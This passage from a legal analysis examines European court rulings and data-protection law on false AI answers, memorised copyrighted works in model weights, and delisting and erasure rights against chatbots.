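Two German courts had dealt with complaints about false AI answers in September 2025. In Frankfurt, plastic surgeons challenged an AI Overview about penis enlargement using competition law, which restricts how a dominant company may treat other businesses. PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit* reports that the court dismissed the application because the text was "ultimately not false" when read as a whole. But the judges thought it entirely possible that an incorrect overview could unlawfully obstruct a business. A competition claim could avoid the dispute over whose statement an overview is, but it works only against a dominant company and does not obviously help a private person.

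The Hamburg case concerned xAI's chatbot Grok, which had falsely claimed on X that the campaign group Campact was funded by taxpayers. According to heise online's *LG Hamburg*, Campact obtained a temporary injunction that requires xAI to prevent its AI from repeating the claim. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* explains that Campact learned of the claim because Grok's conversation was publicly accessible on X. Most chatbot conversations are private, so others may never find out what a model has generated about them. The case is relevant beyond search engines because the court made the order against a model's developer over a post on the chatbot's own account.

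The strongest disagreement with the Munich judgment came four days later, in a Berlin decision, LG Berlin II (2026). A company in a perfume group argued that Google was using its trademarks in AI Overviews and AI Mode, a search feature that answers questions in a conversation. When users asked for imitations of a particular brand, the AI listed cheap imitations of the company's perfumes and linked to the sellers.

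The Berlin court rejected the claim. Under EU trademark law, a company uses a trademark only if it actively controls the use and makes the trademark part of its own commercial communication. The court held that Google had merely created a new format for search results. In its view, users understand that the AI summarises other people's pages and do not expect Google to create its own content, so Google does not need to distance itself from the summary's contents.

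The two results are compatible. The Berlin case concerned a different area of law, and the court had no reason to think that the AI had invented the imitations. The perfume company also made clear that it was not accusing Google of ignoring a complaint. But the courts disagree about how users understand an overview. The Berlin court also went too far when it wrote that the content depends exclusively on what third parties have published, since the Munich overviews contained accusations that no third party had made.

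Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach and finds support for it in the EU's code of practice on the transparency of AI-generated content, which does not treat providers as having authored everything their models generate. This support is weak, because a code about transparency need not settle who is liable for a false statement. The Munich judges also noted that the AI Act leaves people's existing legal remedies in place.

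A court in Aachen agreed with the Munich court on 24 September 2026. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the case of a professor of medicine who had recently left a university hospital. Google's AI Mode generated claims that his employer had suspended him, that he had a criminal conviction and that he had been involved in several employment lawsuits. All of this concerned another former professor. He complained to Google on the day he learned of the claims, but Google refused to act, and it did not act on a lawyer's letter either. The court then prohibited the three versions of the text he had objected to.

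The Aachen court held that Google could easily have checked the claims by putting the professor's objections to its own AI, which would have concluded that the statements were false. That is a poor test, since a chatbot may accept an objection just because someone has made it. A guilty person could use the same method to remove a true report. The Munich court's method of comparing the answer with its sources is more reliable, and it would have worked here if the sources identified the other professor.

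| Court and date | Service | Area of law | Was the disputed text false? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt, 10 September 2025 | Google's AI Overviews | Competition | No, when read as a whole | Application dismissed |
| Hamburg, 23 September 2025 | Grok's account on X | Personality rights | Yes | Injunction |
| Munich, 28 May 2026 | Google's AI Overviews | Personality rights of companies | Yes, for most of the claims | Injunction on most claims |
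| Berlin, 1 June 2026 | Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode | Trademarks and unfair competition | Not the issue | Application dismissed |
| Aachen, 24 September 2026 | Google's AI Mode | Personality rights | Yes | Injunction |

### The appeal

Google announced in June that it would appeal the Munich judgment, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). No decision on the appeal had been reported by early December.

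All five cases were urgent proceedings before regional courts, where judges decide quickly and can rely on sworn statements instead of full evidence. Under Germany's code of civil procedure, such cases cannot reach the Federal Court of Justice. That court can therefore reconsider its search and autocomplete rules for generated answers only if someone brings an ordinary lawsuit and appeals it that far.

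## Is a memorised text a copy inside the model?

Courts have dealt most directly with faithful reproduction in copyright cases, where the usual complaint is that a model reproduced a text accurately. The closer an answer comes to the original wording of a song or a news report, the stronger the owner's claim. Most of the defamation cases, by contrast, concern models making up accusations.

A copyright owner can complain about the copy that appears on screen when a chatbot recites a text. The owner can also complain about the copy that has been in the model's weights since training, if one exists.

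A copy on the user's screen is easier to prove and prevent than one in the model's weights, because it arises only when a user receives the text. A developer can stop it with an output filter, which blocks or rewrites an answer before the user sees it. A filter would not remove a copy in the weights, which would exist even if nobody asked for the text. Any company that stored the weights on its servers would also hold a copy, even if it had only licensed the model and never seen the training data. Developers of open-weight models would be the most exposed to liability. Researchers have got Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to reproduce nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* book. If a court held that the model contains a copy of the book, Meta would be distributing that copy with every download.

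Whether or not a memorised text counts as a copy inside the model, any copyright claim belongs to the owner of the wording. If a chatbot recites a blog post that falsely accuses a doctor of taking bribes, the blogger may be able to sue for copyright infringement, but the doctor can't.

### The lyrics case in Munich

GEMA, which licenses music in Germany for composers, lyricists and publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine songs. The songs included Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken", according to Chambers' *The historic ruling of the Regional Court in Munich*. GEMA argued that GPT-4 and GPT-4o stored the lyrics in their weights and could reproduce them almost identically. OpenAI replied that its models store no specific texts and only reflect statistical patterns.

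On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court largely sided with GEMA against OpenAI. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports that simple questions were enough to make the models produce large parts of the lyrics word for word. The court was convinced that the models contained the lyrics in reproducible form and held that this was itself a reproduction under copyright law. According to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI*, it ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany.

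The EU's copyright exception for text and data mining lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for computer analysis, unless the owner has opted out. The court held that the exception did not cover memorised lyrics or their reappearance in answers, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*. Some commentators took this to mean that the exception never covers AI training. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) argues instead that the judgment confirms developers can rely on the exception as long as training doesn't lead to memorisation.

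The court dismissed one of GEMA's claims, that ChatGPT had violated the lyricists' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. OpenAI was therefore held liable for the lyrics its models reproduced correctly, but not for the false attributions.

The court also had to decide who had made the copies in the answers, since a user had asked for each one. It held OpenAI responsible. Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit* relays the court's press release, which says that the prompts were simple and that OpenAI had selected the lyrics as training data, trained the models and designed their architecture. The specific words of each answer came from the models, not from the user. OpenAI also ran the service, as Google does with AI Overviews, so the court did not have to separate the roles of developer and operator.

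According to Conventus Law's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court*, the judges accepted that removing training data from a finished model is hard, but still required OpenAI to prevent further infringements. The judgment is not final, and Hogan Lovells lists OpenAI's appeal as pending before Munich's Higher Regional Court.

### Finding a melody in the weights

On 31 July 2026 the same chamber applied its reasoning to music, in a case GEMA had brought against Suno, an American company whose program turns short text prompts into songs. A summary by the legal publisher Conventus Law describes how the court established that a work was in the weights.

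The case concerned the music of six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". GEMA's prompts contained the lyrics, a style and the title, but nothing about melody, harmony or rhythm. Suno's program still generated recognisable versions of the original tunes. The court concluded that the melodies came from the model rather than the lyrics, because a composer could set the same words to different music.

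Suno objected that its weights could not hold even 1% of its training data. The court answered that GEMA claimed only that the weights held these six works.

Suno also said that GEMA had provoked the results with 338 prompts, entering identical ones between 4 and 176 times. The court replied that repeating a prompt does not steer a model, because the input, the weights and the probabilities stay the same. This is correct, although more attempts make at least one match more likely. If the true rate for a song were 1 in 176, a thousand people entering the prompt once each would have a 99.7% chance of getting at least one match between them.

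Copyright owners in the EU control reproduction "in any form", so the court didn't mind that the songs existed only as probabilities spread across many weights. The court compared the model to a JPEG image, whose information can also be scattered through the file, and to an MP3, which discards details people can't hear. In the lyrics case it had described the works as taken over completely, but here it found it enough that the weights had absorbed part of a work's content and not only general patterns.

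The court then held that Suno infringed copyright by offering the model to the public. On this view, the infringement is complete once users have access, even if nobody retrieves one of the songs. Suno could not pass responsibility to its users or rely on the EU's hosting exemption, because its model had memorised the works and reproduced them in response to open-ended prompts. A developer could still argue that it was a mere intermediary if its model reproduced a work only after a user had pushed it towards that result.

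The Munich court held that the mining exception covers the copies a developer makes while assembling training data, but not the works that end up in the weights. It added that if current technology cannot prevent memorisation, the exception does not cover training on protected works at all. Eunseo Hong of Courthouse News reports that Google's lawyer acknowledged at a hearing in another case that statistical systems cannot completely rule out memorised output. If that is true and other courts follow the Munich ruling, hardly any language model trained on protected works would qualify for the exception.

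The court found that the songs were in the weights partly because of how Suno defended itself. It refused to appoint an expert because Suno had not engaged with the research in evidence or offered another explanation for the matches. A better-prepared developer could contest the same evidence, and Suno can appeal.

### What Getty did not argue

A week before the lyrics judgment, the High Court in London appeared to reach the opposite conclusion. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, had sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. By the time of the ruling, Getty had dropped its claims about training and about the images users received. Getty accepted there was no evidence that Stability had trained the model in the UK, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*.

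Getty's remaining claim was for secondary infringement. British law forbids importing or dealing in an "infringing copy", and an article made abroad can count as one if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. The judge accepted that an "article" could be something intangible, such as a model. But she held that an infringing copy has to be a copy, and that Stable Diffusion stored none of Getty's photographs. Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims* quotes her as saying it was not enough that the photographs were copied while the model was being made.

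The two courts disagree less than their results suggest. The law firm Slaughter and May points out that Getty never argued that the model is a copy of its photographs or includes one. Getty argued that the law did not require a copy. GEMA argued that the lyrics were in the weights and presented answers that contained them. A British novelist who extracted a whole book from a model could argue, as Getty did not, that the model contains a copy.

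Getty's theory is also broader than GEMA's in one respect, because it depends on how the developer made the model, not on what the model contains. If it succeeded, it could apply to models that had memorised nothing. The High Court gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025 because, the judge said, the point could have "far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (Tobitt, 2025, *Getty vs Stability AI copyright ruling UK*). Hogan Lovells lists this appeal as pending too.

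Even a victory might achieve little against chatbots and other hosted services. Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that Stable Diffusion's weights enter the UK only when someone downloads them, while the web version runs on servers abroad. Stability could withdraw the download and keep the website, so the law would discourage developers from releasing weights without affecting hosted models. OpenAI could similarly move its servers out of Germany, but German users would still receive the lyrics, and the Munich court treated that as a separate infringement.

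### Are weights more like a recording or a set of statistics?

A. Feder Cooper and the law professor James Grimmelmann argue in *The Files are in the Computer* (2024) that a model is a copy of whatever it has memorised. American copyright law defines a copy as an object that holds a work in fixed form and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, directly or "with the aid of a machine or device". A DVD qualifies even though people need a player to watch it, and Cooper and Grimmelmann think model weights that hold a novel qualify too.

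They also reject the comparison between a model and a video recorder, which will copy any programme its owner chooses. A model is much better at producing some texts than others because of its training. They argue that the copying happened during training, so a passage the model reproduces only reveals a copy that was already there.

Andres Guadamuz, a law scholar at the University of Sussex, takes the other side. In *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (2026), he and Bonadio argue that training encodes patterns and does not fix a work's expression. They declare funding from Google, the defendant in the case they analyse. In *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright* (2026), Guadamuz objects to treating training and output as one question. If they are separate acts, an infringing answer does not by itself make the model an infringing copy. Okoń raises a related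 doubt about the Munich judgment in *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law*, questioning whether a probabilistic encoding that nobody can perceive should count as a reproduction.

Another objection to the evidence is that the output may partly reflect the prompt, which the user chooses and which may include part of the work. This is a good reason to distrust an experiment that gives the model half a page and counts a short continuation as proof. But Llama 3.1 70B generated almost all of a novel from the first few words, so the rest of the text must have come from its weights.

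Guadamuz's description fits most of what a model learns, because memorisation is rare on average. But a file can hold a work without looking like one, as an MP3 stores a recording in numbers that mean nothing to a person looking at them. Chatbots' randomness doesn't decisively distinguish models from such files, because software can always pick the most probable token, which makes the model give the same continuation each time.

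Cooper and Grimmelmann seem to be right that a model contains a copy of a text when a short prompt reliably makes it output the whole text. Their argument is less convincing for a passage that appears once in several thousand attempts. The Munich court's comparison with a JPEG does not help much there, because a JPEG opens as the same picture every time.

### The dolphins of Lake Balaton

*Like Company v. Google* is the first case on generative AI before the EU's Court of Justice. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, accuses Google of using the sites' articles to train its Gemini chatbot and to answer users' questions. The company relies on the press publishers' right, which is related to copyright and lets publishers control online use of their publications. The European Copyright Society, a group of scholars, urged the judges to be cautious.

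Advocate General Maciej Szpunar delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. The opinion does not bind the Court, though the Court often follows such advice. The Court had not ruled by early December.

Szpunar advises the Court not to answer the two questions about training. There is no evidence that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and in his view training is not an "online use" of a press publication. He still concludes that the mining exception generally permits training. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, explains that this permission has two conditions. Developers must have lawful access, so they cannot use obvious pirate sites or bypass technical barriers. They must also respect machine-readable opt-outs, such as a robots.txt file, which lists what automated programs may fetch from a website. This general permission is hard to reconcile with the Munich court's suggestion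 that unavoidable memorisation would exclude training altogether.

Szpunar discusses the trained model in the same hypothetical part of his opinion, where he warns that some of his views are provisional. If the judges follow his advice about which questions to answer, they will not decide whether a memorised text is a copy in the weights, and national courts could keep reaching different answers. Verfassungsblog (2025), a site for legal scholarship, had predicted that the Court could probably avoid this "tricky question", while accepting that there are reasonable arguments for treating a model as a copy.

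Most of Szpunar's advice concerns retrieval. When Gemini fetches an article to answer a question, he considers this an online use, but not necessarily an infringement. The publisher's right covers an article's form of expression, but not the facts it reports. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) gives two factors: whether the chatbot reached the article unlawfully, for example by getting round a paywall, and whether the answer reuses the article's expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs to read the original.

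A chatbot that fetched the newspaper's report of the twenty-year-old theft conviction and retold it sentence by sentence in slightly different words could therefore still infringe the newspaper's right.

According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), Like Company's own example probably fails this test. In 2023 one of the company's sites reported that a singer called Kozsó dreamed of bringing freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. When someone later asked Gemini to summarise the article, it described a 25-metre pool on the Tihany peninsula and critics who feared for the environment. Gemini can't have copied those details from the article, because they weren't in it.

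Google argued that publishers who put articles online for free implicitly consent to chatbots' using them, but Szpunar rejected this.

He also addresses whether the company or the user performs the infringing act. A chatbot generally makes articles available to the public when their expression is systematically recognisable in its answers. The company that provides it is responsible if such use is inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken credible and effective measures to prevent that use. As Cornelißen notes, the opinion does not specify which measures would be enough.

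Szpunar's test is more lenient than the Munich court's approach. The court held Suno directly responsible because its model had memorised the songs and reproduced them in response to open-ended prompts, and it placed the risk of memorisation on the developer. Under Szpunar's test, a company whose business does not depend on reproducing articles could escape responsibility for an occasional lapse by taking good precautions, which resembles a duty of care more than publisher liability. But Szpunar was writing about fetched articles, which a company can identify and compare with the answer, while the Munich court was dealing with works held in the model's weights, where there is no list of works to check the answer against.

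### Outputs in American fair-use cases

American copyright law has no mining exception, so developers rely on fair use, a general defence for which courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market. The Munich court applied American law to Suno's training in the United States and compared the case with two Californian rulings from 2025, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. Conventus Law reports that the court found those cases different because the authors' works in them had not reappeared in the models' outputs. The judge in *Bartz* wrote that if users had seen infringing outputs, the authors "would have a different case".

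An author's chances may therefore depend on how much of their book the model happens to have memorised, which was almost nothing for Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*.

Songs reappeared in Suno's output, and the Munich court found that all four American fair-use factors counted against the company. The court's view of American law does not bind American judges, and it did not decide whether a model's weights count as copies under that law.

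A developer can also lose a copyright case when its tool's answers reproduce none of the protected text. Ross Intelligence used Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in court opinions, to train a rival legal search tool. The tool showed users the opinions but not the headnotes. Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Third Circuit affirms copyright in Westlaw headnotes and rejects fair use defense* reports that the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit still rejected Ross's fair-use defence.

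## Do delisting rights reach a trained model?

Defamation and copyright law do little for the man with the twenty-year-old theft conviction, because the newspaper's report is true and the newspaper owns the copyright. European data-protection law may help him more, because it sometimes restricts the use of accurate information. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the EU since 2018, covers personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. Most of its duties fall on the controller, the party that decides why and how to process the data. People can ask a controller to correct inaccurate data about them (rectification) and, on certain grounds, to delete data about them (erasure). They can often also object to a use of their data, and the controller must then stop unless it has compelling grounds not to.

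### From a name to a page

The right to delisting comes from *Google Spain and Google* (2014), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU). In 1998 the Spanish newspaper *La Vanguardia* printed two notices of a property auction connected with Mario Costeja González's social security debts. In 2010 a Google search for his name still led to them, although the proceedings had ended years earlier. Spain's data-protection authority rejected his complaint against the newspaper, which a ministry had ordered to print the notices to attract bidders, but upheld his complaint against Google.

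Google argued that it was not a controller, because its search engine treated all web pages alike and Google neither knew about nor controlled the personal data on them. The CJEU disagreed. A search engine collects, organises and stores data from web pages and discloses it to users, and it makes no difference that the same data already appeared online. Google decided the purposes and means of this activity, which was separate from the newspaper's. The judges were also concerned that anyone who types a name into a search engine gets a structured overview of what the internet contains about that person, which would otherwise be very hard to assemble.

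Delisting affects only searches for the name, so people can still find the page with other search terms, such as the date of the auction. The person requesting delisting does not have to show that the information is false or harmful. Even accurate data can become unlawful to process if they are excessive or no longer relevant, given the purpose and the time that has passed.

Under the Court's balancing test, the person's rights to privacy and data protection override, as a rule, both the search engine's economic interest and the public's interest in finding the information by searching for the name. The outcome can change depending on how sensitive the information is and what role the person plays in public life. For example, a politician's fraud conviction would probably stay in the results.

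### Borders, convictions and proof

The CJEU decided two further cases involving France's data-protection authority, the CNIL, on 24 September 2019. In *Google v CNIL*, the CNIL had fined Google for refusing to delist links worldwide. The Court held that EU law requires delisting on a search engine's versions for all member states, but not elsewhere. Google must also, if necessary, take steps to prevent or seriously discourage people in the EU from reaching the links through a foreign version. National authorities may still order worldwide delisting after weighing the rights involved. Google uses location signals to hide a delisted link from people in the requester's country. According to its help page, *European privacy requests Search removals FAQs*, users outside the UK could still see a link delisted after a British request if they used a non-European version of the site.

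The other case, *GC and Others v CNIL*, concerned sensitive data and criminal proceedings. EU law generally allows the processing of conviction data only under official control or where a statute permits it. A search engine would struggle to check every page it indexes against that rule in advance, so the Court held that the rule applies when someone requests delisting. Even if the search engine may keep a link to a report of an earlier stage of the proceedings, it must arrange the results to reflect the person's current legal position. For example, a report of an acquittal should appear above older reports of the charge.

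In *TU and RE v Google* (2022), two people objected to articles they considered false. The Court held that anyone requesting delisting on this ground must show that the information, or a part of it that is not minor, is manifestly inaccurate. They need only provide evidence they could reasonably be expected to find, and they don't have to win a court case against the publisher first. The search engine doesn't have to investigate, and it can keep the link if the evidence doesn't make the inaccuracy obvious, unless a court rules otherwise. This resembles the German rule that search engines need to act only on obvious infringements, and it creates the same problem for the doctor, who may have no document that proves the blog's accusation false.

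### How often Google agrees

Google received 1,728,375 delisting requests between May 2014 and mid-February 2025, when the published series ends, according to Google's *Requests to delist content under European privacy law*. The requests covered 6,809,234 web addresses. Google delisted 3,028,798 of these addresses, or 51.3% of those it decided on, and kept 2,876,931. The rest were still pending or needed more information. In the last year of the series, about 3,400 requests arrived each week. Adult private individuals have made about 91% of all requests since 2016.

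Google reviews delisting requests manually and considers factors such as a past crime, the requester's job and any public office. In one Belgian case, someone asked it to delist five news articles about a person sentenced in 2006 to seven years in prison for rape and sexual abuse. Google kept four of the links because of the severity of the crime, the sentence and the time since it had ended, and asked for more information about the fifth. The man convicted of theft has a stronger case, but his request could still fail.

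### Why the newspaper can keep its article

A newspaper and a search engine can process the same information under different rules. EU law requires member states to make exceptions for journalism, and the CJEU thought a newspaper might qualify for these but a search engine apparently would not. The two also have different interests in the information and affect the person differently. An old article that few people would find otherwise can do much more harm when it appears in a search for someone's name.

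The newspaper's protection has limits. In *Hurbain v Belgium* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, accepted a Belgian order requiring the newspaper *Le Soir* to anonymise an article in its online archive. The article named a driver who had caused a fatal accident in 1994. Such an order changes the article for every reader, whereas delisting affects only people who search for the name.

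AI developers could try to claim the exception for journalism, since their chatbots also inform the public. A newspaper that licensed a model to help people search its archive might succeed. A chatbot that answers any question about any person is much closer to a search engine, because nobody at the company has judged whether the man's conviction is newsworthy.

### What *Russmedia* changed for hosts

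Until recently, a website that hosted other people's posts usually had to act only once it knew a post was unlawful. That changed for some personal data on 2 December 2025, when the CJEU decided *X v Russmedia Digital*. An anonymous user of the Romanian marketplace publi24.ro had posted a false advertisement for sexual services with a woman's photographs and phone number. SCL's *ECJ rules online marketplaces are responsible for personal data in user ads* reports that a Romanian court awarded her €7,000, but an appeal court overturned the award because it considered the site a mere host.

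The CJEU held that the marketplace was a controller because it made the advertisement available online, even though a user had written it. Before publishing an advertisement that contains sensitive data, such as information about someone's sex life, the operator must check whether the advertiser is the person described. PwC's *Responsibility of online marketplace operator for processing data contained in advertisements* explains that if the advertiser is someone else, the operator must obtain proof of the person's explicit consent or refuse to publish, unless another exception applies. The EU's exemption for hosts does not relieve the operator of these duties.

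Wilson Sonsini's *CJEU Rules on Online Marketplaces' Liability for User Content Under the GDPR* (2025) calls the CJEU's ruling a departure from long-standing case law on hosts. Woods (2025), in *Image rights and false claims*, notes that some commentators question how far the ruling extends to other situations. The case concerned sensitive data in advertisements, and a marketplace can check each advertisement before publication.

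AI developers have little use for the hosting exemption, so the ruling could matter more to them as a precedent for checks in advance. Under *GC*, a search engine has to deal with sensitive data when someone complains, because it did not publish the page and can't check the whole web. A developer also collects too much text to check by hand, which supports treating it like a search engine. But its model composes the answer, which makes the developer look more like a publisher.

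### Do weights contain personal data?

If a chatbot tells a user about the man's conviction, the company running it is processing personal data. Data-protection authorities have disagreed about whether the model's weights also contain personal data when nobody is asking about him.

Hamburg's data-protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that delisting rights do not reach a trained model. In its view, the weights contain no information about a particular person because they only describe how fragments of words relate to one another. It argued that successful extraction of training data doesn't change this, partly because extraction can require disproportionate effort. People could therefore demand correction or deletion of a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not of anything in the model. A company could also lawfully use a model that its developer had trained unlawfully,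 as long as the company's own use complied with the GDPR.

In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a different position in its Opinion 28/2024. The Board wrote that information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters (quoted in Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026, *Models in the dark*). It would treat a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if two risks are insignificant: that someone could extract personal data about people in the training text directly from the model, and that a user could obtain such data by asking questions, even unintentionally. Authorities must assess these risks case by case and consider every method that someone is reasonably likely to use.

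The Board's approach fits the research on memorisation better. If a short question reliably produces someone's birthplace, the information must be in the model in some form. The Munich court reasoned the same way about song lyrics. A large chatbot model trained on the open web would probably fail the Board's test.

A model that fails that test doesn't necessarily contain data about everyone in its training text. Grasshoff and colleagues conclude that the controller has to examine the model itself, because finding a report in the training data doesn't show that the model memorised it.

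On Hamburg's view, a company could fully meet the man's request by keeping the conviction out of its chatbot's answers. On the Board's view, he can also direct his request at the weights, and a developer that lets people download the weights may be disclosing his data to them.

### What a person can demand

People can exercise a right of erasure only against a data controller. Zhang, Finckenberg-Broman and colleagues (2023), in *Right to be Forgotten in the Era of Large Language Models*, argue that developers, like Google, are controllers because they take personal data from the web, use them for purposes that differ from the original publishers', and make them easier to find and combine. They also argue that a company cannot avoid its duties by calling a commercial chatbot a research preview. The argument that developers are controllers is persuasive for training, because the developer decides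 what data to collect and why. When another company runs the chatbot, that company also decides how to use people's data and may be a controller for the answers.

It is harder to determine what the controller must do. According to Grasshoff and colleagues, the CNIL accepts in its guidance that a controller generally can't identify a particular person within a model's weights. A controller that demonstrates this can refuse the request. Grasshoff and colleagues warn that reading this broadly would create a dangerous loophole. The GDPR partly addresses the problem by letting people supply extra information that makes identification possible. If the man sends the company the question he asked and the answer that described his conviction, the company can hardly claim not to know which data he means.

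Retraining the model without the disputed data would be the clearest way to comply, but it is very expensive. The CNIL considers that a controller may in principle refuse an erasure request because of that cost. Juliussen and colleagues, whose work Grasshoff and colleagues discuss, argue instead that people have a legal right to full retraining, because no other method comes with a proven guarantee.

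The GDPR's wording gives Juliussen and colleagues some support. Article 17 mentions cost when it requires a controller to tell others about an erasure request, but not when it requires the erasure itself. A court is still unlikely to order a developer to repeat its entire training run for each successful request. *Google Spain* requires a search engine to comply "within the framework of its responsibilities, powers and capabilities", and a court could apply the same limit to developers and accept a cheaper remedy. It would then have to decide whether blocking an answer counts as erasure when the information stays in the weights.

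A request may also miss most copies of the data. Developers adapt one another's models, and personal data in the original can pass into an unknown number of new ones. Grasshoff and colleagues call the new models "models in the dark", because the person affected rarely knows they exist. A controller that has shared the data must tell the recipients about an erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A developer that has let anyone download its weights may not know who the recipients are.

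Google can hide a link from users in one country and show it to users in another. A chatbot company can do the same with answers, but a change to the model's weights affects users everywhere unless the company maintains a separate European model. Removing the conviction from a model used worldwide would therefore go further than *Google v CNIL* requires of a search engine.

### False details and the noyb complaints

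Rectification is a better remedy than erasure for fabricated claims, because a fabricated claim may not exist in the model until someone asks a question. The GDPR requires controllers to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or delete inaccurate data. False information about a real person still counts as personal data, since otherwise nobody could ask for a correction.

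In April 2024, the Austrian privacy group noyb tested this rule by filing a complaint against OpenAI with the Austrian data protection authority. It did so on behalf of a public figure for whom ChatGPT kept giving wrong dates of birth. According to noyb, OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date, and could block it only by blocking all answers about that person.

The second complaint, noyb (2025), concerns a much more serious falsehood. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT what it knew about him, and it generated a story in which he had murdered two of his sons and tried to murder the third. According to Dawn, the story also included true details about his life, which could make it more convincing. He told reporters he was most afraid that someone could read it and believe it.

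The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* reports that OpenAI has since updated its model, and that noyb argues the false information may still be in the training data. That argument is weak if ChatGPT made the murders up, because the story would never have been in the training data. It is more plausible that the model could invent a similar story again. noyb wants the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model so that it stops producing inaccurate results. Fine-tuning could at least reduce that risk.

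Holmen does not have to prove that OpenAI was negligent or that anyone else read the story and thought less of him, the two obstacles that defeated Mark Walters in Georgia. OpenAI may also find it harder to rely on warnings about possible errors. In May 2024 a taskforce set up by the European Data Protection Board took the preliminary view that such warnings are useful but do not satisfy the duty of accuracy. But the duty requires reasonable steps, not perfection.

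No authority has decided whether OpenAI broke the rule in Holmen's case. He complained to the Norwegian authority in March 2025, and the Irish Data Protection Commission then took the lead because OpenAI's European base is in Ireland. In late November 2026, noyb's website still listed the complaint as pending, with no entry since June 2025. By March 2026, only Italy's authority had issued a decision on ChatGPT's launch, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Someone who needs to stop a false accusation quickly would do better to seek an injunction like those German courts have granted.

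### The Italian fine

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million on 2 November 2024. According to the Court of Rome's (2026) summary of the decision, the Garante found that OpenAI had not shown that it identified a legal basis for training ChatGPT's models on personal data before the training began. The Garante also objected to OpenAI's privacy policy, its lack of age checks, and its failure to report a data breach to the Garante or run an information campaign that the Garante had ordered in 2023. None of these findings concerned false answers about named people.

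On 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the Garante's whole decision without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country where a company has its main EU base leads cross-border cases. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU base on 15 February 2024, during the Italian proceedings. The Garante argued that it could still punish infringements that had ended before that date. The court held that the Garante should have transferred the case to Ireland because the Garante had not yet reached a final decision.

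Commentators disagree about whether the Irish authority will take up the allegations. The law firm ADVANT Nctm expects it to in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026). In *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga doubt that it can, because the conduct ended before OpenAI had a recognised base in Ireland. If they are right, no authority may be able to punish what OpenAI did when it launched ChatGPT. They suggest the CJEU may need to settle the point.

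The annulment leaves Europe without a final ruling on whether developers may train on people's data without asking them. The Garante still changed OpenAI's behaviour, though more by temporarily banning ChatGPT in Italy in March 2023 than by fining the company. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, OpenAI introduced a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and an age check within weeks of the ban. To lift the ban, the Garante also required OpenAI to let people have false details corrected, or deleted if correction was technically impossible.

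### A proposed change to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for a company that can't identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use. A company that stores a licensed model and has never seen the training text might argue that, for it, the weights contain no personal data. This argument would be weaker once a user typed in the man's name and the model returned his conviction.

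Another proposed provision covers sensitive data, such as health information, that remain in a training set or model despite precautions. A developer that found such data would have to remove them. If removal took disproportionate effort, it would have to prevent the model from using them in its answers or otherwise disclosing them. This would settle part of the dispute over retraining, because the law would expressly accept blocking as a substitute for deletion. But the provision would not help the man with the theft conviction, because the GDPR covers criminal convictions in a separate article.

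In February 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the EU's data-protection supervisor opposed the narrower definition of personal data. In June, ADVANT Nctm still considered the package's outcome undecided.

### The old conviction

The man can now find the same true report in several places, and his chances of having it removed differ in each. The table assumes that he lives in the EU, has no public role and has not reoffended.

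| Where the conviction appears | What he can request | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The newspaper's website | Removal of the article or his name | Usually refusal, because of the exception for journalism; a court may occasionally order the newspaper to anonymise the article |
| Search results for his name | Delisting | Good prospects, since the theft is old and he is a private person |
| A chatbot's answer based on a page it fetched | An end to the use of that page in answers about him | Probably the same balancing test as for a search engine |
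| A chatbot's answer from its weights | Erasure, or an end to the use of his data in answers | A strong case against the answer, but no settled rule on whether the company must change the weights |
| A copy of an open-weight model on someone else's computer | Erasure by whoever runs it | Little prospect, because he may never find them and the GDPR does not cover purely personal use |

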